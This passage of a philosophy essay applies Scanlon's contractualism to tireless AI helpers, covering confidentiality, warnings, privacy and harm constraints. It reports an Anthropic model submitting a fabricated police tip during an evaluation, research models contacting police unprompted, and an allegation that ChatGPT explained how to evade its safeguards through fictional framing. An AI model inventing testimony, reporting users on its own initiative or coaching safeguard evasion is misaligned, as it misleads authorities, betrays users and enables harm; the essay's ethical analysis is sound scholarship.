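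She has more to lose if the system passes on what she tells it. She may have to explain that she started building before she had permission. If the system disclosed such things whenever someone else would gain from knowing them, she could not use it for anything that mattered. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes Anthropic research in which models tried to contact the police when users asked for something that might be illegal. Its author knew of no case outside research, but a careful person who had read about the tests might still tell a system less.

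Promises raise the same problem, since Scanlon lets an assurance yield to serious need but not to every larger gain. His account of why promises bind starts from people's reasons for wanting to give assurances and rely on them. Scanlon argues that the person who has to keep a promise cannot easily complain about the burden, because she could have avoided it by not making the promise. That argument applies to a company that finds its promise of confidentiality inconvenient, but not to somebody in danger, who had no say in what the company promised its customers. If such promises always bound, a company could abolish its system's duties to strangers with one sentence in its terms of use, and anyone who might need a warning could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this.

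According to Scanlon, a person's need can justify breaking a promise only if it would have been wrong not to help her had there been no promise. For human beings, this test rules out most requests. I may not break a promise to have lunch with a friend in order to help a stranger choose curtains, because I had no duty to help him choose them in the first place. A burden-free agent may well have had that duty, so the test rules out almost nothing for it. Whether the agent may break a promise then depends almost entirely on how much the exception would damage the assurance that promises provide, and an exception for helping people choose curtains would make that assurance worthless.

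Users' reasons therefore limit the agent's duty to aid in many of the ways that a human helper's own burdens would have. They protect the woman with the planning appeal from having her secrets revealed for the sake of small benefits to other people, even if the agent has no interests of its own.

On Scanlon's view, an agent with no burdens is no freer than a person to break a promise in order to help someone. He asks which exceptions to the rule about promises people could reasonably reject. The woman has the same reason to want her secrets kept whether she tells them to a solicitor or a machine, and a stranger's need is no greater because the machine can easily help him. The philosopher W. D. Ross instead held that in such cases we have to decide whether the duty to keep a promise or the duty to help is more pressing. On his approach, an agent's duty to help could look very pressing when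 it has no burdens to set against it.

The number of users matters less than an AI company might hope. Scanlon has reconsidered the case of Jones, the technician in the transmitter room, and now points out that the television company led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken their money for it. He still thinks that Jones's pain is clearly a sufficient reason to disappoint them. The company therefore doesn't owe any of them the match during the interruption, so there are no such obligations to add up. The number of viewers does matter when the company schedules routine maintenance. Similarly, an AI company with fifty million subscribers should avoid installing updates at the busiest hour, but a delay of a few seconds in fifty million answers would not justify refusing to send one man an ambulance.

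### The Warning case with other stakes and worse evidence

In the Warning case, a system checking invoices for a property company found signs of carbon monoxide in a tenant's flat. Suppose the company has promised the boiler firm to keep its records confidential. The table shows the answers that seem right to me as we vary what the tenant stands to lose and how good the evidence is.

| What is at stake | Clear evidence | Doubtful evidence |
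|---|---|---|
| The tenant's life | Text her at once, and call the emergency services if she does not reply | Text her, and tell her how doubtful the reading is |
| A £300 overcharge | Tell the property company, which can correct the bill | Ask the property company to check |
| A misspelt middle name | Mention it to the property company if this disturbs nobody | Leave it alone |

An exception for the tenant's life hardly weakens the boiler firm's assurance of confidentiality, because it covers only signs that somebody is about to die, and the firm has no good reason to want those kept secret. The £300 probably matters more to the tenant than secrecy about one invoice matters to the firm. But if that were enough to justify disclosure, the firm could never know which of its records would stay private. Telling the property company breaks no promise and will usually get the tenant her money.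 If the property company told the system to hide the error, it would be asking for help in cheating her, and the question would then be about harm rather than aid.

Doubtful evidence makes less difference to the first row than one might think. Suppose the system checks a million flats, ten of which have a dangerous leak. It detects 99% of leaks and wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of safe flats. It will warn roughly ten tenants who are in danger and 10,000 who are not, so a tenant who gets the text has about a one in a thousand chance of being in danger.

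Most of us would still want the text. If the tenant could otherwise expect to live another forty years, a thousandth of that is about two weeks, while a false alarm means half an hour on the pavement. But if the system checks every night, each safe tenant would be woken three or four times a year and would soon learn to ignore it. The people in real danger would lose most from this, so they have reason to want the system to wait for better evidence before it wakes anyone, even though waking people is no burden to the system.

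This comparison is fairly easy because one person would both benefit from a true alarm and put up with a false one.

### Privacy and unwanted help

The tenants might also object to the checking itself. An agent that never tires seemed to have a duty to search every file for people in danger, unless those people had reason to object. Scanlon's remarks on privacy suggest that they often have such a reason.

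Scanlon thinks my reason to want some privacy, like my reason not to want to be hit, does not depend on convention. But we need conventions to settle which observations count as intrusions. We treat a sealed letter as private and a postcard as more or less public, and we could have drawn the line somewhere else. Once people have a reasonable practice of this kind, Scanlon thinks violating it is wrong even if nothing else bad follows. His general rule, which he calls the Principle of Established Practices, applies to a practice that is needed to avoid something we all have strong reason not to want, provided the practice is widely accepted and neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome.

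A system that reads a tenant's private messages in case she is in danger may wrong her even if it finds nothing and keeps no copy, because she has lost some of her security against intrusion. Scanlon adds that people have reason to want others to regard parts of their lives as off limits. A machine could perhaps give her that security without regarding any part of her life this way.

Her objection applies much more to some ways of looking for danger than to others. A program that examined only the gas readings and kept no record would be rather like a smoke alarm, which nobody considers an invasion of privacy. Tenants could reasonably reject a practice that prohibited even this, because the prohibition would protect very little privacy and some people would die as a result. The duty to search therefore survives in this narrow form. It applies to the thousandth building as much as to the first,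 since the tenants object to what the system reads, not to how much it has already searched.

Many uses of AI have no settled practice yet. Scanlon thinks the duty to help establish one requires more than quietly following the rule one prefers, and might involve saying publicly which rule one will follow. By this standard, a developer that chose a sensible rule about when its systems would warn or report people, but kept it secret, would not have done its part, because users cannot rely on an assurance they have never heard of.

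People may also object to help that is meant for them. Imagine a man whose grocery order shows that he has started drinking again. The system mentions this tactfully, and he wishes it hadn't. Being told may not leave him worse off, but he wants to run his own life. This complaint usually disappears if the system asks first or waits until he wants advice. If he is unconscious and in danger, the system can't ask him, but we can assume that he would rather be saved. If he is awake, understands the danger and refuses help, the system should normally leave him alone, unless he is also putting his neighbours at risk.

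Dependence takes longer to become a burden. Having one letter drafted for her does a student no harm, but after ten years of this she may be unable to write a letter of complaint by herself. Many trivial burdens have added up, as they did for the passer-by, but here they fall on the person receiving the help. This is the closest we have come so far to a point at which the system has helped enough. But the duty ends because she prefers to manage alone, and if she changes her mind next week, the system has no ground for refusing. Her objection also carries very little weight when a life is at stake, since nobody wants to die for the sake of becoming self-reliant.

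### Mistakes about other people

Cases are harder when helping one person means accusing another. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. The tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story on a radio station's website. Though it had seen nobody, the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch.

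Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model left the name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have replied. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published an account two days later. That account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called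 the delay unacceptable and pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

The model was not trying to help anyone, but the case shows who would bear the burden of a false tip that got through. Detectives would lose time, a family might have false hope for a day or two, and someone who lived on that street and fit the description might have to explain where he had been. A person who sends false tips has to spend his own time on them and may worry about being prosecuted. An agent with no burdens has neither reason to stop, so the lack of burdens that seemed to make its duty to help unlimited also removes an ordinary check on its mistakes. That gives other people a stronger reason to want a rule about what it may report.

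They also have reason to fear that a threat will go unreported. In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province is now suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in a Californian court. It alleges that the company had flagged conversations linked to the shooting and did not warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (22 September 2026). MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) indicates that the shooter had already had an account banned.

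A second allegation is that ChatGPT gave the shooter advice. Follman (2026) describes these conversations in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* and in an earlier article in *Mother Jones*. The *Mother Jones* article says that ChatGPT explained how to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. If the allegation is true, the chatbot contributed to the harm. That would be a different complaint from the one about failing to warn, and a constraint against harming would cover it even if nobody had a duty to aid.

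Only the complaint about failing to warn bears on premise 4. Banning the account would not have protected the people in the school, because a ban only ends the company's dealings with a dangerous person. The shooter's interest in confidentiality is negligible beside their lives, but a principle about warnings has to cover everyone whose conversations a company flags, including crime novelists and people who are furious with a former employer. Whoever had to decide could not yet know which conversations would come before a shooting, so whether OpenAI acted wrongly depends on how good the evidence was at the time.

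Suppose that ten of a million users are planning an attack, and that the company's system makes errors at the same rates as the gas detector. It would flag the ten and about 10,000 others. If the company reported them all, the police might visit thousands of innocent people. Unlike the tenants, these people could not be told that the alarm was for their own protection. A police force that could investigate fifty reports a week would need nearly four years to get through all the reports. The people in danger would be no safer, because the ten correct reports would be mixed in with thousands of false ones. A general duty to report on weak evidence would therefore defeat its own purpose, much like a general right to demand organs.

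Instead of reporting everyone or no one, the system could pass what it flags to a trained employee, who would look for a named place, a date or a weapon. If she spent ten minutes on each conversation, the work would take her about a year. If she cleared 99 of every 100 innocent people and missed none of the ten, the police would receive about 110 reports, which they could investigate in a little over two weeks. One salary is a trivial burden for a large company when people's lives depend on the work. The innocent users might still dislike having a stranger read their conversations, but that is much easier to bear than a police search, and they would have less reason to complain if the company had told them beforehand.

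Bystanders can also object to the power that reporting would give an AI company, even if the reports were perfectly accurate. A company whose systems took part in most of a country's private conversations, and decided which of them to report to the police, would have a great deal of power over people who had not elected it and could not remove it. This is a weak objection to any particular warning, since saving a tenant from suffocating matters more than limiting a company's power. It is a strong objection to a general authority to watch people and intervene in secret, and it hardly applies to help that somebody has asked for.

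### Whether the agent is ever free to choose

Suppose an AI system learns something in confidence, and disclosing it could spare a third person moderate harm. We can compare principles that require the system to disclose it, require it to keep quiet, or let it do either. For human helpers, the permissive principle is often the most attractive. Some American states allow a therapist to warn the police about a dangerous patient but don't require it. A therapist has a reason of her own to favor such a law, because it protects her from being sued whichever way she decides.

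Without such reasons, it is hard to find anyone who would want the permissive principle. The person at risk could not count on being warned, and the person who confided in the system could not count on its silence. They would prefer different firm rules, but each is less secure without one. Other people's burdens therefore tend to set boundaries between cases where the agent must help and cases where it must not.

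Earlier it seemed possible that tenants' dislike of having their files read would defeat a duty to search the files without making it wrong to search them. That would require tenants who minded a search every time but did not mind one whenever the agent chose. There may be a few such people, but most would surely prefer to be asked, and then it is up to them whether their files are searched.

The system still has some freedom. If two tenants need a warning equally urgently and it must warn one first, it may pick either. It may also have to use judgment, because no developer can write a rule for every case. But this discretion does not make helping optional, just as a doctor who may choose which patient to see next may not go home instead. In some cases the reasons may not settle whether to break a confidence, since Scanlon allows that some claims about reasons may be neither true nor false.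 Developers would still have to choose a rule for those cases, and it could be a firm one.

Premise 4 is false as it stands. The burdens of owners, users, recipients and bystanders do limit what a burden-free agent must do, and because of them it need not do many small favours for outsiders. But these burdens don't give the agent any claim to rest. Suppose a tenant wants help with a form, the owner is happy for the agent to help, and nobody else's money, time or privacy is at stake. The agent must help her even if it has already done so nine hundred times.

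## Why victims can reject principles that permit harm

According to premise 1, people can reasonably reject principles that permit others to harm them, because of what the harm would do to them. Since people want to avoid dying of heart failure as well as being killed, a contractualist has to explain why the person an agent would kill has an objection that the person it would leave to die lacks. If the explanation depended on burdens to the agent, an agent without burdens would have neither constraints against harm nor limits on its duty to aid.

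### Transplant

Suikkanen presents the difficulty through Thomson's Transplant case. A surgeon called David has five patients. One needs a heart, and the others need a liver, a stomach, a spleen and a spinal cord. All five have the same rare blood type, and David learns of a healthy man who has it too. David can kill this man and give his organs to the five patients, or leave him alone and let them die. Most people think he must leave the man alone.

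A contractualist compares a principle that requires David to do nothing with one that requires him to kill a healthy man to save five patients. Each patient would die under the first principle, and the healthy man would die under the second. The strongest objections to the two principles are therefore equally strong, so contractualism seems unable to explain why the killing would be wrong.

The same difficulty arises with one patient. If only the heart patient is waiting, one man dies whatever David does, and David might as well toss a coin. Most of us would find that almost as shocking as the verdict that he may kill one man to save five. This case is better for finding an explanation because it avoids the separate problem of whether five objections can outweigh one.

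In a sentence from his 1998 book that David McNaughton and Piers Rawling quote in *Deontology*, Scanlon says that we have reason to prevent pain "and stronger reason not to cause" it. But this sentence doesn't explain why the reason not to cause pain is stronger.

Suikkanen thinks contractualists can accommodate a constraint against harm, because what their theory forbids depends on what they count as a burden. If receiving a typed thank-you note were a serious burden, contractualism would presumably forbid typing them. Similarly, a contractualist can hold that being killed by another agent gives someone a stronger reason to object than being left to die, in which case the healthy man's objection outweighs the heart patient's.

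This makes contractualism consistent with the constraint but doesn't explain why the constraint holds. Suikkanen warns that if we counted only the objections of people who already distinguish killing from letting die, we would be taking the distinction for granted. A claim about burdens avoids this circularity, because calling something a burden doesn't yet mean calling it wrong, but we still need to know why being killed is the greater burden.

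Joe Carlsmith argues in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* that being killed is no worse for the victim than being left to die. In one of his cases, Maria can save Wilfred only by giving up her own life. In the other, she can save her own life only by running him over. Most people think she may save herself in the first case but not in the second, though Wilfred loses the same life, family and future either way. Carlsmith thinks it would be absurd to spend money on ensuring that any avalanche that crushed Wilfred was one a bystander had failed to prevent rather than one a bystander had caused. It would be better to give the money to Wilfred's children. If Wilfred replied that Maria *wrongs* him only if she runs him over, he would be assuming the difference we are trying to explain.

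Carlsmith argues against the idea that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is important in itself. He allows that it may have practical justifications, based on the benefits of having certain norms or dividing responsibility in certain ways, and he does not think these need be weaker. So a contractualist can agree with him that Wilfred's two deaths are equally bad, and still argue that living under a principle that lets people run one another over would be worse than living under one that lets them refuse to die for one another.

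### Explanations that depend on the agent

Suikkanen also describes a form of contractualism that counts the burden of having to kill. Citing Brand-Ballard, he says a theory with constraints cannot consider only what happens to the victims. If David had to kill an innocent man, he might carry the memory for the rest of his life, which gives him a strong reason to reject a principle requiring him to do it.

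A burden-free machine in David's job would have no such reason. If David's distress were what made the killing wrong, a hospital could avoid the wrong by having the machine kill instead, but the healthy man would still have reason to object. The explanation is incomplete even for human surgeons. David's distress gives him a reason to reject a principle that *requires* him to kill, but a principle that merely permits killing would let him refuse, and a more callous surgeon could still act on it.

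A simpler explanation is that helping people is much more burdensome than refraining from harming them. A woman can refrain from killing everyone in the world even while she sleeps, but rescuing a few dozen people might take all her savings. On this explanation, victims of harm and people in need have equally strong objections. The difference is that the woman has strong objections to a principle that requires constant rescues and almost none to one that forbids her to kill.

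Suppose, for illustration, that the loss of a life has a weight of 100, that never killing anyone burdens the woman by 1, and that a lifetime of rescues burdens her by 120. The victim's objection outweighs the woman's objection to never killing, but not her objection to a lifetime of rescues. For a burden-free agent, both burdens are 0. If the difference in burden were the only reason killing is more objectionable than failing to rescue, it would be just as objectionable for this agent to let someone drown as to drown them.

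This would not matter much in ordinary cases, where the agent can both refrain from killing and help, but in Transplant it cannot do both. With one patient waiting, any objection to killing the healthy man would apply equally to letting the heart patient die. Victims could still complain about being harmed, but there would be no constraint, because a constraint has to hold even when others would gain as much from the harm as the victim would lose.

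The light burden of avoiding harm is not the whole explanation even for human beings, which helps premise 1. Maria's life is at stake in both of Carlsmith's cases, so sparing Wilfred would burden her as much as rescuing him. Most people still think that she may refuse only the rescue. Someone might reply that a rule against running people over burdens nearly everybody very little, and that Maria is just unlucky. But the rule could include an exception for drivers who would otherwise die. Those drivers have as strong a reason to want that exception as they have to want permission to refuse a fatal rescue, so the size of the burden gives us no ground for granting one and not the other.

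Carlsmith also considers a package deal in which Maria may put her own life first when someone needs rescuing and in return accepts that she may not kill. He sees no clear reason why the permission and the constraint should come together. A burden-free agent would gain nothing from the deal, since it has no use for the permission. Anyone who thinks agents must accept constraints in exchange for such permissions would have to conclude that an agent without the permissions need not accept the constraints.

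If burden-free agents are to have constraints, then, these must rest on what potential victims have reason to want.

### Security of life and body

Scanlon says we have reason to want people not to kill us, and also to want security, the justified confidence that they won't. His 2025 paper does not discuss Transplant, but this second reason can break the tie between the healthy man and the heart patient.

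Suppose 20 people in a town of 100,000 die each year because they can't get an organ transplant. The town then permits surgeons to kill one healthy person for each patient they save. Twenty people still die each year, so a resident's chance of dying in one of these ways is still one in 5,000. But she now has a reason to avoid blood tests, and she may prefer to live with a pain in her side rather than see a doctor. She has lost security without gaining any life expectancy. A healthy person can therefore reject the principle without claiming that being killed is a worse way to die.

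If each killing saved five patients, surgeons would kill four people a year and nobody would die for lack of an organ. A resident's risk would fall to one in 25,000. Her loss of security would then have to outweigh this reduction in risk, which makes Thomson's original case harder than the case with one patient.

A surgeon might propose to kill only when nobody could find out, so that the residents would feel as safe as before. This resembles a familiar objection to utilitarians who defend rules by their good effects, which is that if a rule exists only to promote some good, there is no reason to keep it when breaking it would promote that good better. Scanlon responds, as he does with promises, by asking whether people could reject a principle that allowed such exceptions, since it would weaken security in general. If secret killing were permitted, the residents might still feel safe, but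 they would no longer be justified in feeling that way.

None of this depends on burdens to the surgeon. White could demand the battery in the mountain hut without exposing herself to similar demands, but a machine that does David's job is neither donor nor patient. The donor and the patient are both human, and either might have been in the other's place. They have the same reasons for and against the principle as they would if the surgeon were human. Murphy's doubts about imagining that everyone accepts a principle also have less force here, because a developer can put the principle into general use among all copies of a system by giving them the same instructions.

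The heart patient can also appeal to security, since Scanlon counts being able to rely on assistance as a form of it. But I am safe from being killed only if everyone who could kill me refrains, whereas one rescuer may be enough to save me. In a related comment, a reader of Carlsmith's essay points out that if a driver refuses to take an injured man to hospital, the next driver may stop for him, but if the first driver runs him over, the next one may be too late.

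This difference disappears when only one agent can help. If a burden-free machine is alone beside a pond and watches a child drown, the child's objection seems about as strong as it would be if the machine had pushed her in. The security explanation preserves the constraint in cases like Transplant, where somebody must lose. But when the machine could easily have helped, the explanation gives us little reason to think that failing to help is less serious than killing.

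For a burden-free agent, it may then matter less whether something counts as harming or as failing to help. Carlsmith describes a client who phones his financial adviser to stop him from mistakenly making a donation that would save a life. If this is killing, the client has done something terrible, but if it is letting someone die, he has done what most people do every day. A burden-free agent that cancelled the same donation, when nobody minded the expense, would have acted wrongly in either case.

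### Whether people could trust the agent

In *Civic Trust*, Preston-Roedder (2017) bases constraints on civic trust. I have civic trust in people if I am not afraid to deal with them even though they could harm me, and if I rely on their goodwill to keep them from misusing what they know about me. Without it, I would have to rely on secrecy, threats or constant watchfulness. A person is worthy of this trust if nothing in her character makes it inappropriate.

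Someone who steals laptops from unlocked offices is not worthy of it. Police officers may be, even if they are willing to put bystanders at some risk while chasing a violent criminal. Their willingness does not raise anyone's overall risk of harm, and they treat a bystander's vulnerability only as a reason against the chase.

Preston-Roedder also imagines a man who observes no constraints and will do whatever produces the best results. His willingness to harm some people to help others may make everyone safer on average, but people would still have reason to be careful about what they let him learn about them. A burden-free agent without constraints would be very similar. If it managed a hospital's records, a patient would gladly tell it about her penicillin allergy, but she might hesitate to tell it her blood type, because it could use that information to decide whether to take her organs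 for other patients.

This explanation relies on the aims of potential victims. Preston-Roedder says that if everyone always had decisive reason to promote the greatest good, it would make no sense to hide from someone who promotes it. He also thinks a constraint may be weaker where people don't much mind the loss, as some landowners might not mind losing a strip of field. Human beings care a great deal about keeping their hearts and livers, no matter who would remove them. But a burden-free machine would have no reason to distrust another machine that would use it for spare parts.

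The requirements of trust do not exactly match the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Preston-Roedder describes a doctor who would let a patient die to give his organs to other people. She would not kill anyone, but patients with healthy organs would have good reason to be wary of her. He therefore thinks that a trustworthy person must not *intend* harm, whether by causing it or by letting it happen, and must not do harm that serves as a means to good results, even if the harm is unintended.

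His example of unintended harm is a nurse who keeps giving a terminally ill patient a painkiller that may hasten death, although a safer one is available. She does this only because she dreads an argument with the aggressive doctor who prescribed the drug, not because she wants the patient's organs, which happen to be usable. A burden-free AI nurse would not dread the argument, but it would be equally untrustworthy if it treated the usable organs as a justification for continuing the drug.

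Scanlon could not adopt a rule about intentions, because he denies that they bear directly on whether an act is permissible. Suikkanen discusses another pair of cases that shows the problem most clearly. One bomber destroys a school to terrorise the enemy's population. Another destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the school next door will be destroyed too. The children die in both cases, so comparing their objections does not distinguish the bombers. But Scanlon's principles are claims about which considerations are sufficient reasons for acting, so he can ask whether people could reject a principle that treats the usefulness of a patient's organs as a reason to withhold treatment, and it seems clear that patients could.

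The main problem with the trust explanation is that it seems to attribute the wrong complaint to the victim. If David tried to kill the healthy man, the man would object to losing his life, not to having to be wary of surgeons. Preston-Roedder offers trust as only part of the rationale for constraints, and concedes that it does not fully explain why people have the authority to demand that others observe them.

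One part of his account does depend on the agent. He thinks that untrustworthy people are cut off from everyone around them, and that the wish to avoid this isolation adds to our reasons for observing constraints. A burden-free agent would not mind being isolated. But Scanlon separates the question of content (what makes acts right or wrong) from the question of acceptance (why we should take those standards seriously). Isolation bears only on acceptance, so the patients have the same reasons to reject a principle that lets a machine take their organs, whether or not the machine has any reason of its own to want their company.

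### Inviolability

The philosopher Frances Kamm, like Quinn and Nagel, connects constraints with a status called inviolability. People are inviolable to the extent that others may not treat them in certain ways, even to bring about a greater good. This status depends on what is permissible, not on what happens. If David must leave the healthy man alone, the heart patient dies, but he dies as someone whom nobody was permitted to kill for his organs. If David may kill the man, the patient survives but loses that status, as does everyone else.

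This explanation does not involve any burden to the agent, but Preston-Roedder objects that many different sets of constraints would make people inviolable in some respect and to some degree. We therefore cannot determine from this status alone whether to prohibit doing harm or intending it, or which exceptions to allow.

A critic could also propose the rival status of being someone whom others must save whenever they can. Among humans, this status would bring burdens as well as benefits, because everyone would have to do the saving. If burden-free agents did the saving instead, people could have this status without the burdens and also be inviolable. The two statuses conflict only in cases like Transplant, where the argument needs a further reason for preferring inviolability.

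It may also seem odd to argue that people have a status because it would be good to have it, since wanting a status is usually no evidence of having it. Contractualism makes the argument less odd, because it holds that moral principles depend on what people have reason to want. Scanlon nevertheless declines to use the argument. He thinks Kamm's idea describes an attractive feature of the relations that morality establishes between people, which bears on the question of acceptance but is not a reason for rejecting a principle. On his view, people gain inviolability from justified constraints, and it cannot help to justify those constraints.

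### What belongs to the victim and to the agent

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) appeals to rights to defend the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. He argues that a person's body belongs to him only if he has a special say in what others may do to it. If David could take the healthy man's heart whenever this would prevent greater harm to others, the heart would not belong to the man, because his interests would count for no more than anyone else's in deciding what happened to it.

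Victims can have a complaint that has little to do with welfare. If a nurse takes a pint of blood from a sleeping man to save a stranger, he may never notice the loss, but he can still object to her using his body without asking. It is less clear that his objection outweighs the stranger's life. A contractualist also can't just say that the blood is his, but has to explain his objection by the strong reason people have to want control over their own bodies.

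The heart patient might reply that he also wants control over his own body, including whether it keeps working. But he is asking for control over someone else's body as well. If a principle allowed that, he could not count on keeping the new heart, just as White could not count on keeping Grey's organ. In contractualist terms, the belonging explanation therefore also depends on security.

This idea also applies to aid. If my body and belongings are really mine, other people may not simply take them over, and I do not have to give them up just because other people need them. So the idea that forbids David to kill the healthy man also allows the man to refuse to donate a kidney. Constraints and options then have a common source, and neither depends on how much the agent would suffer.

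A burden-free agent must still not harm people, because its potential victims have bodies of their own. But it can refuse to help on grounds of ownership only if helping would take something that belongs to it. The resources it runs on usually belong to other people, who can object for themselves. If they have agreed to let the agent use those resources to help, it has nothing of its own to withhold.

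The question is harder if such an agent can own things. Suppose a court gives it legal title to a warehouse full of blankets that it does not want. If ownership alone entitled it to keep them from others, it could turn away people freezing outside, although keeping the blankets would do it no good. A contractualist should deny that it may do this, because the people outside have a strong reason to reject a principle that protects the agent's ownership, and the agent has no personal reason to want that protection. Artemis, who has projects, may have reason to want such protection for her own body and tools.

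Theologians have long discussed God as an agent who can give without sacrifice. In *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling observe that most modern defences of the permission to do less than the best appeal to the agent's sacrifice. Some people think this concedes too much, because it implies that we would have to do all the good we could if doing so required no sacrifice. Traditional theology denied that God had to do all the good he could. He perhaps owed people lives worth living, but nothing more. If everything belongs to God, that might explain why he may withhold what he could give without sacrifice, but it would not give the same permission to a machine that owns nothing.

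## Harming one person to save several, and whether numbers count

An agent that is never permitted to stop helping can sometimes save several people only by harming someone else. In Thomson's Transplant case, people's wish for security favoured sparing the healthy man as long as only one patient was waiting for an organ. If five are waiting, killing him would lower everyone's risk of an early death, and the wish for security must outweigh that too if it is to justify sparing him. So it matters whether five people's objections can together outweigh one person's. Contractualists have mostly argued about this in rescue cases, where the rescuer harms nobody.

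### Two rocks and one boat

Suppose the tide is rising and a rescuer has time to reach only one of two rocks. Alice is on one, and Ben and Cara are on the other. Most people think the rescuer must save Ben and Cara. This is hard to explain on Scanlon's 1998 theory, which compares each person's objection with only the strongest single objection on the other side. Each of the three will die if the rescuer goes to the other rock, so their objections are equally strong, and the theory seems to allow the rescuer to go to either rock.

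Scanlon tried to avoid this result with a tie-breaking argument, which Suikkanen (2004), in *What We Owe to Many*, traces to Kamm. If Cara were not there, the rescuer could save either Alice or Ben. A principle that still allows either choice when Cara is there treats her life as making no difference. She can object to that, and her claim breaks the tie.

Critics replied that this adds Ben's claim to Cara's, which contractualism does not allow. Suikkanen thinks the argument survives this criticism because Alice's and Ben's claims neutralise each other, Cara's claim then decides the matter alone, and Ben is lucky to be on her rock. A more damaging objection is that the rescuer could toss a coin. Each person would then have a half chance of dying, which is easier to accept than certain death. So if we look only for the principle whose strongest objection is weakest, we should toss the coin.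 Jens Timmermann instead proposes spinning a wheel with a slot for each person. Alice would have a one in three chance of living, and Ben and Cara would each have a two in three chance, since saving either of them saves both. Suikkanen thinks the rescuer obviously must save two people rather than one, so he would count it against any theory if it implied a duty to toss a coin.

Michael Otsuka raised a different difficulty in 2000, and Scanlon now accepts it. Ben and Cara each have a personal reason to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save Alice, but neither reason is sufficient against Alice's equal reason. Cara's complaint that she makes no difference is about how the theory compares people's reasons, not about a further way the principle affects her life. Scanlon thinks it is a good complaint. He used to think the problem was that the theory gave the wrong answer about rescues.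 He now thinks that considering only one opposing reason at a time conflicts with contractualism's basic idea of justifying principles by taking everyone's reasons into account.

### Reasons that add up for one person

In his 2025 account, Scanlon still holds that a person can reject a principle only on the basis of her own reasons. But she must now consider all the reasons on the other side, and these can add up. He gives the example of a father who could stay at work to revise a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Together, these reasons to go home can affect whether he has sufficient reason to stay, and this doesn't require treating his wife and daughter as one person.

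Suppose Alice wants to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save Ben and Cara. She will die if the rescuer acts on it, but Ben and Cara will die otherwise, and each of their lives is a reason for her not to reject it. Scanlon borrows from Kamm and Rahul Kumar the idea that equal reasons counterbalance each other. Ben's reason counterbalances Alice's and Cara's is left over, so it would be unreasonable for Alice to reject the principle.

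That shows the rescuer *may* save the two. To show that the rescuer *must*, we need someone who can reject a principle that permits saving Alice instead. Ben can't count Cara's death as part of his own objection, but he can point out that she will also live if we reject the principle. Her reason counterbalances Alice's, so Ben's own reason is unopposed.

The same method works for larger groups, which the old tie-breaking argument did not cover. Suppose Wendy, Xavier, Yusuf and Zoe are on one rock and three other people are on another. Wendy objects to a principle that lets the rescuer save the three. The three have reasons that oppose hers, but Xavier's, Yusuf's and Zoe's reasons counterbalance those one by one, so Wendy's own reason is sufficient to reject the principle. If Zoe were not there, one of the three opposing reasons would remain to counterbalance Wendy's, and the rescuer could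 go to either rock.

Scanlon grants that this argument may look convoluted for so obvious a conclusion, but he thinks it gives the numbers the right role. The fact that three others would die beside Wendy doesn't make her death worse for her. Their presence only reduces what other people lose, on balance, if she gets her way. The argument also implies that a rescuer who saves the three wrongs each of the four individually. It assumes that everyone's reason is equally strong, which might not be true if the people on one rock were much younger.

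Scanlon points out that, in his account, reasons against rejecting a principle add up but reasons for rejecting it do not. In practice, this asymmetry may do very little to protect a person with a serious claim against a crowd with small ones. Suikkanen describes a case of Parfit's in which Blue and the members of a large group each face 100 weeks of pain. We can spare Blue all 100 weeks, or spare each of the others ten weeks. On Scanlon's 1998 theory, we must help Blue however large the group is.

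Scanlon's new argument covers only equal harms until somebody says how many smaller harms counterbalance a larger one. Suppose that Blue faces a hundred weeks of pain, that each member of a group of eleven faces ten, and that ten weeks count for a tenth as much as a hundred. Olive, one of the eleven, objects to helping Blue. She can't claim the others' pain as hers, but their ten reasons counterbalance Blue's, and hers is left over. Adding up the weeks, 110 against 100, gives the same verdict. The asymmetry affects the explanation of why it would be wrong to help Blue, but not whether it would be wrong. If anything prevents many small benefits from defeating one person's serious claim, it must be something other than the asymmetry.

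### Why a costless helper is not a utilitarian

Scanlon answers that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision at hand, and a good reason may not be relevant to every decision. For example, a man's daughter has a claim to his time that a stranger's daughter doesn't have, even if both girls would equally enjoy having him in the audience.

Suppose that a burden-free AI system operates the transmitter where Jones, the technician, is suffering electric shocks, and that freeing him means cutting off a match that fifty million people are watching. The interruption would cost each viewer one unit of enjoyment, while Jones's pain amounts to 100,000 units. A utilitarian system would leave the broadcast on, because the viewers' total loss would be 500 times as great as his. In Scanlon's view, Jones's need overrides even the assurances that the television company gave its viewers, so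 it also overrides the brief enjoyment of strangers who were promised nothing. If we do not owe it to any viewer to weigh his enjoyment against such pain, there is nothing to add up, and the system must free Jones however many people are watching.

Scanlon has no general account of relevance. He says it depends partly on the decision and on the relationships between the people involved, and he admits that deciding what is relevant is broadly a moral question. He thinks this isn't a problem if contractualism itself can answer the question, but he isn't sure it always can.

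Relevance matters more for a burden-free agent than for a human helper. Ashford argues that contractualism and utilitarianism demand about the same of human beings in the present world. Neither theory allows a burden-free agent to stop helping, but the agent can be required to help different people under each. Utilitarianism requires it to produce the largest total benefit. Under contractualism, it has to consider who could object to being left without help, and some benefits to others do not count against that person's objection at all.

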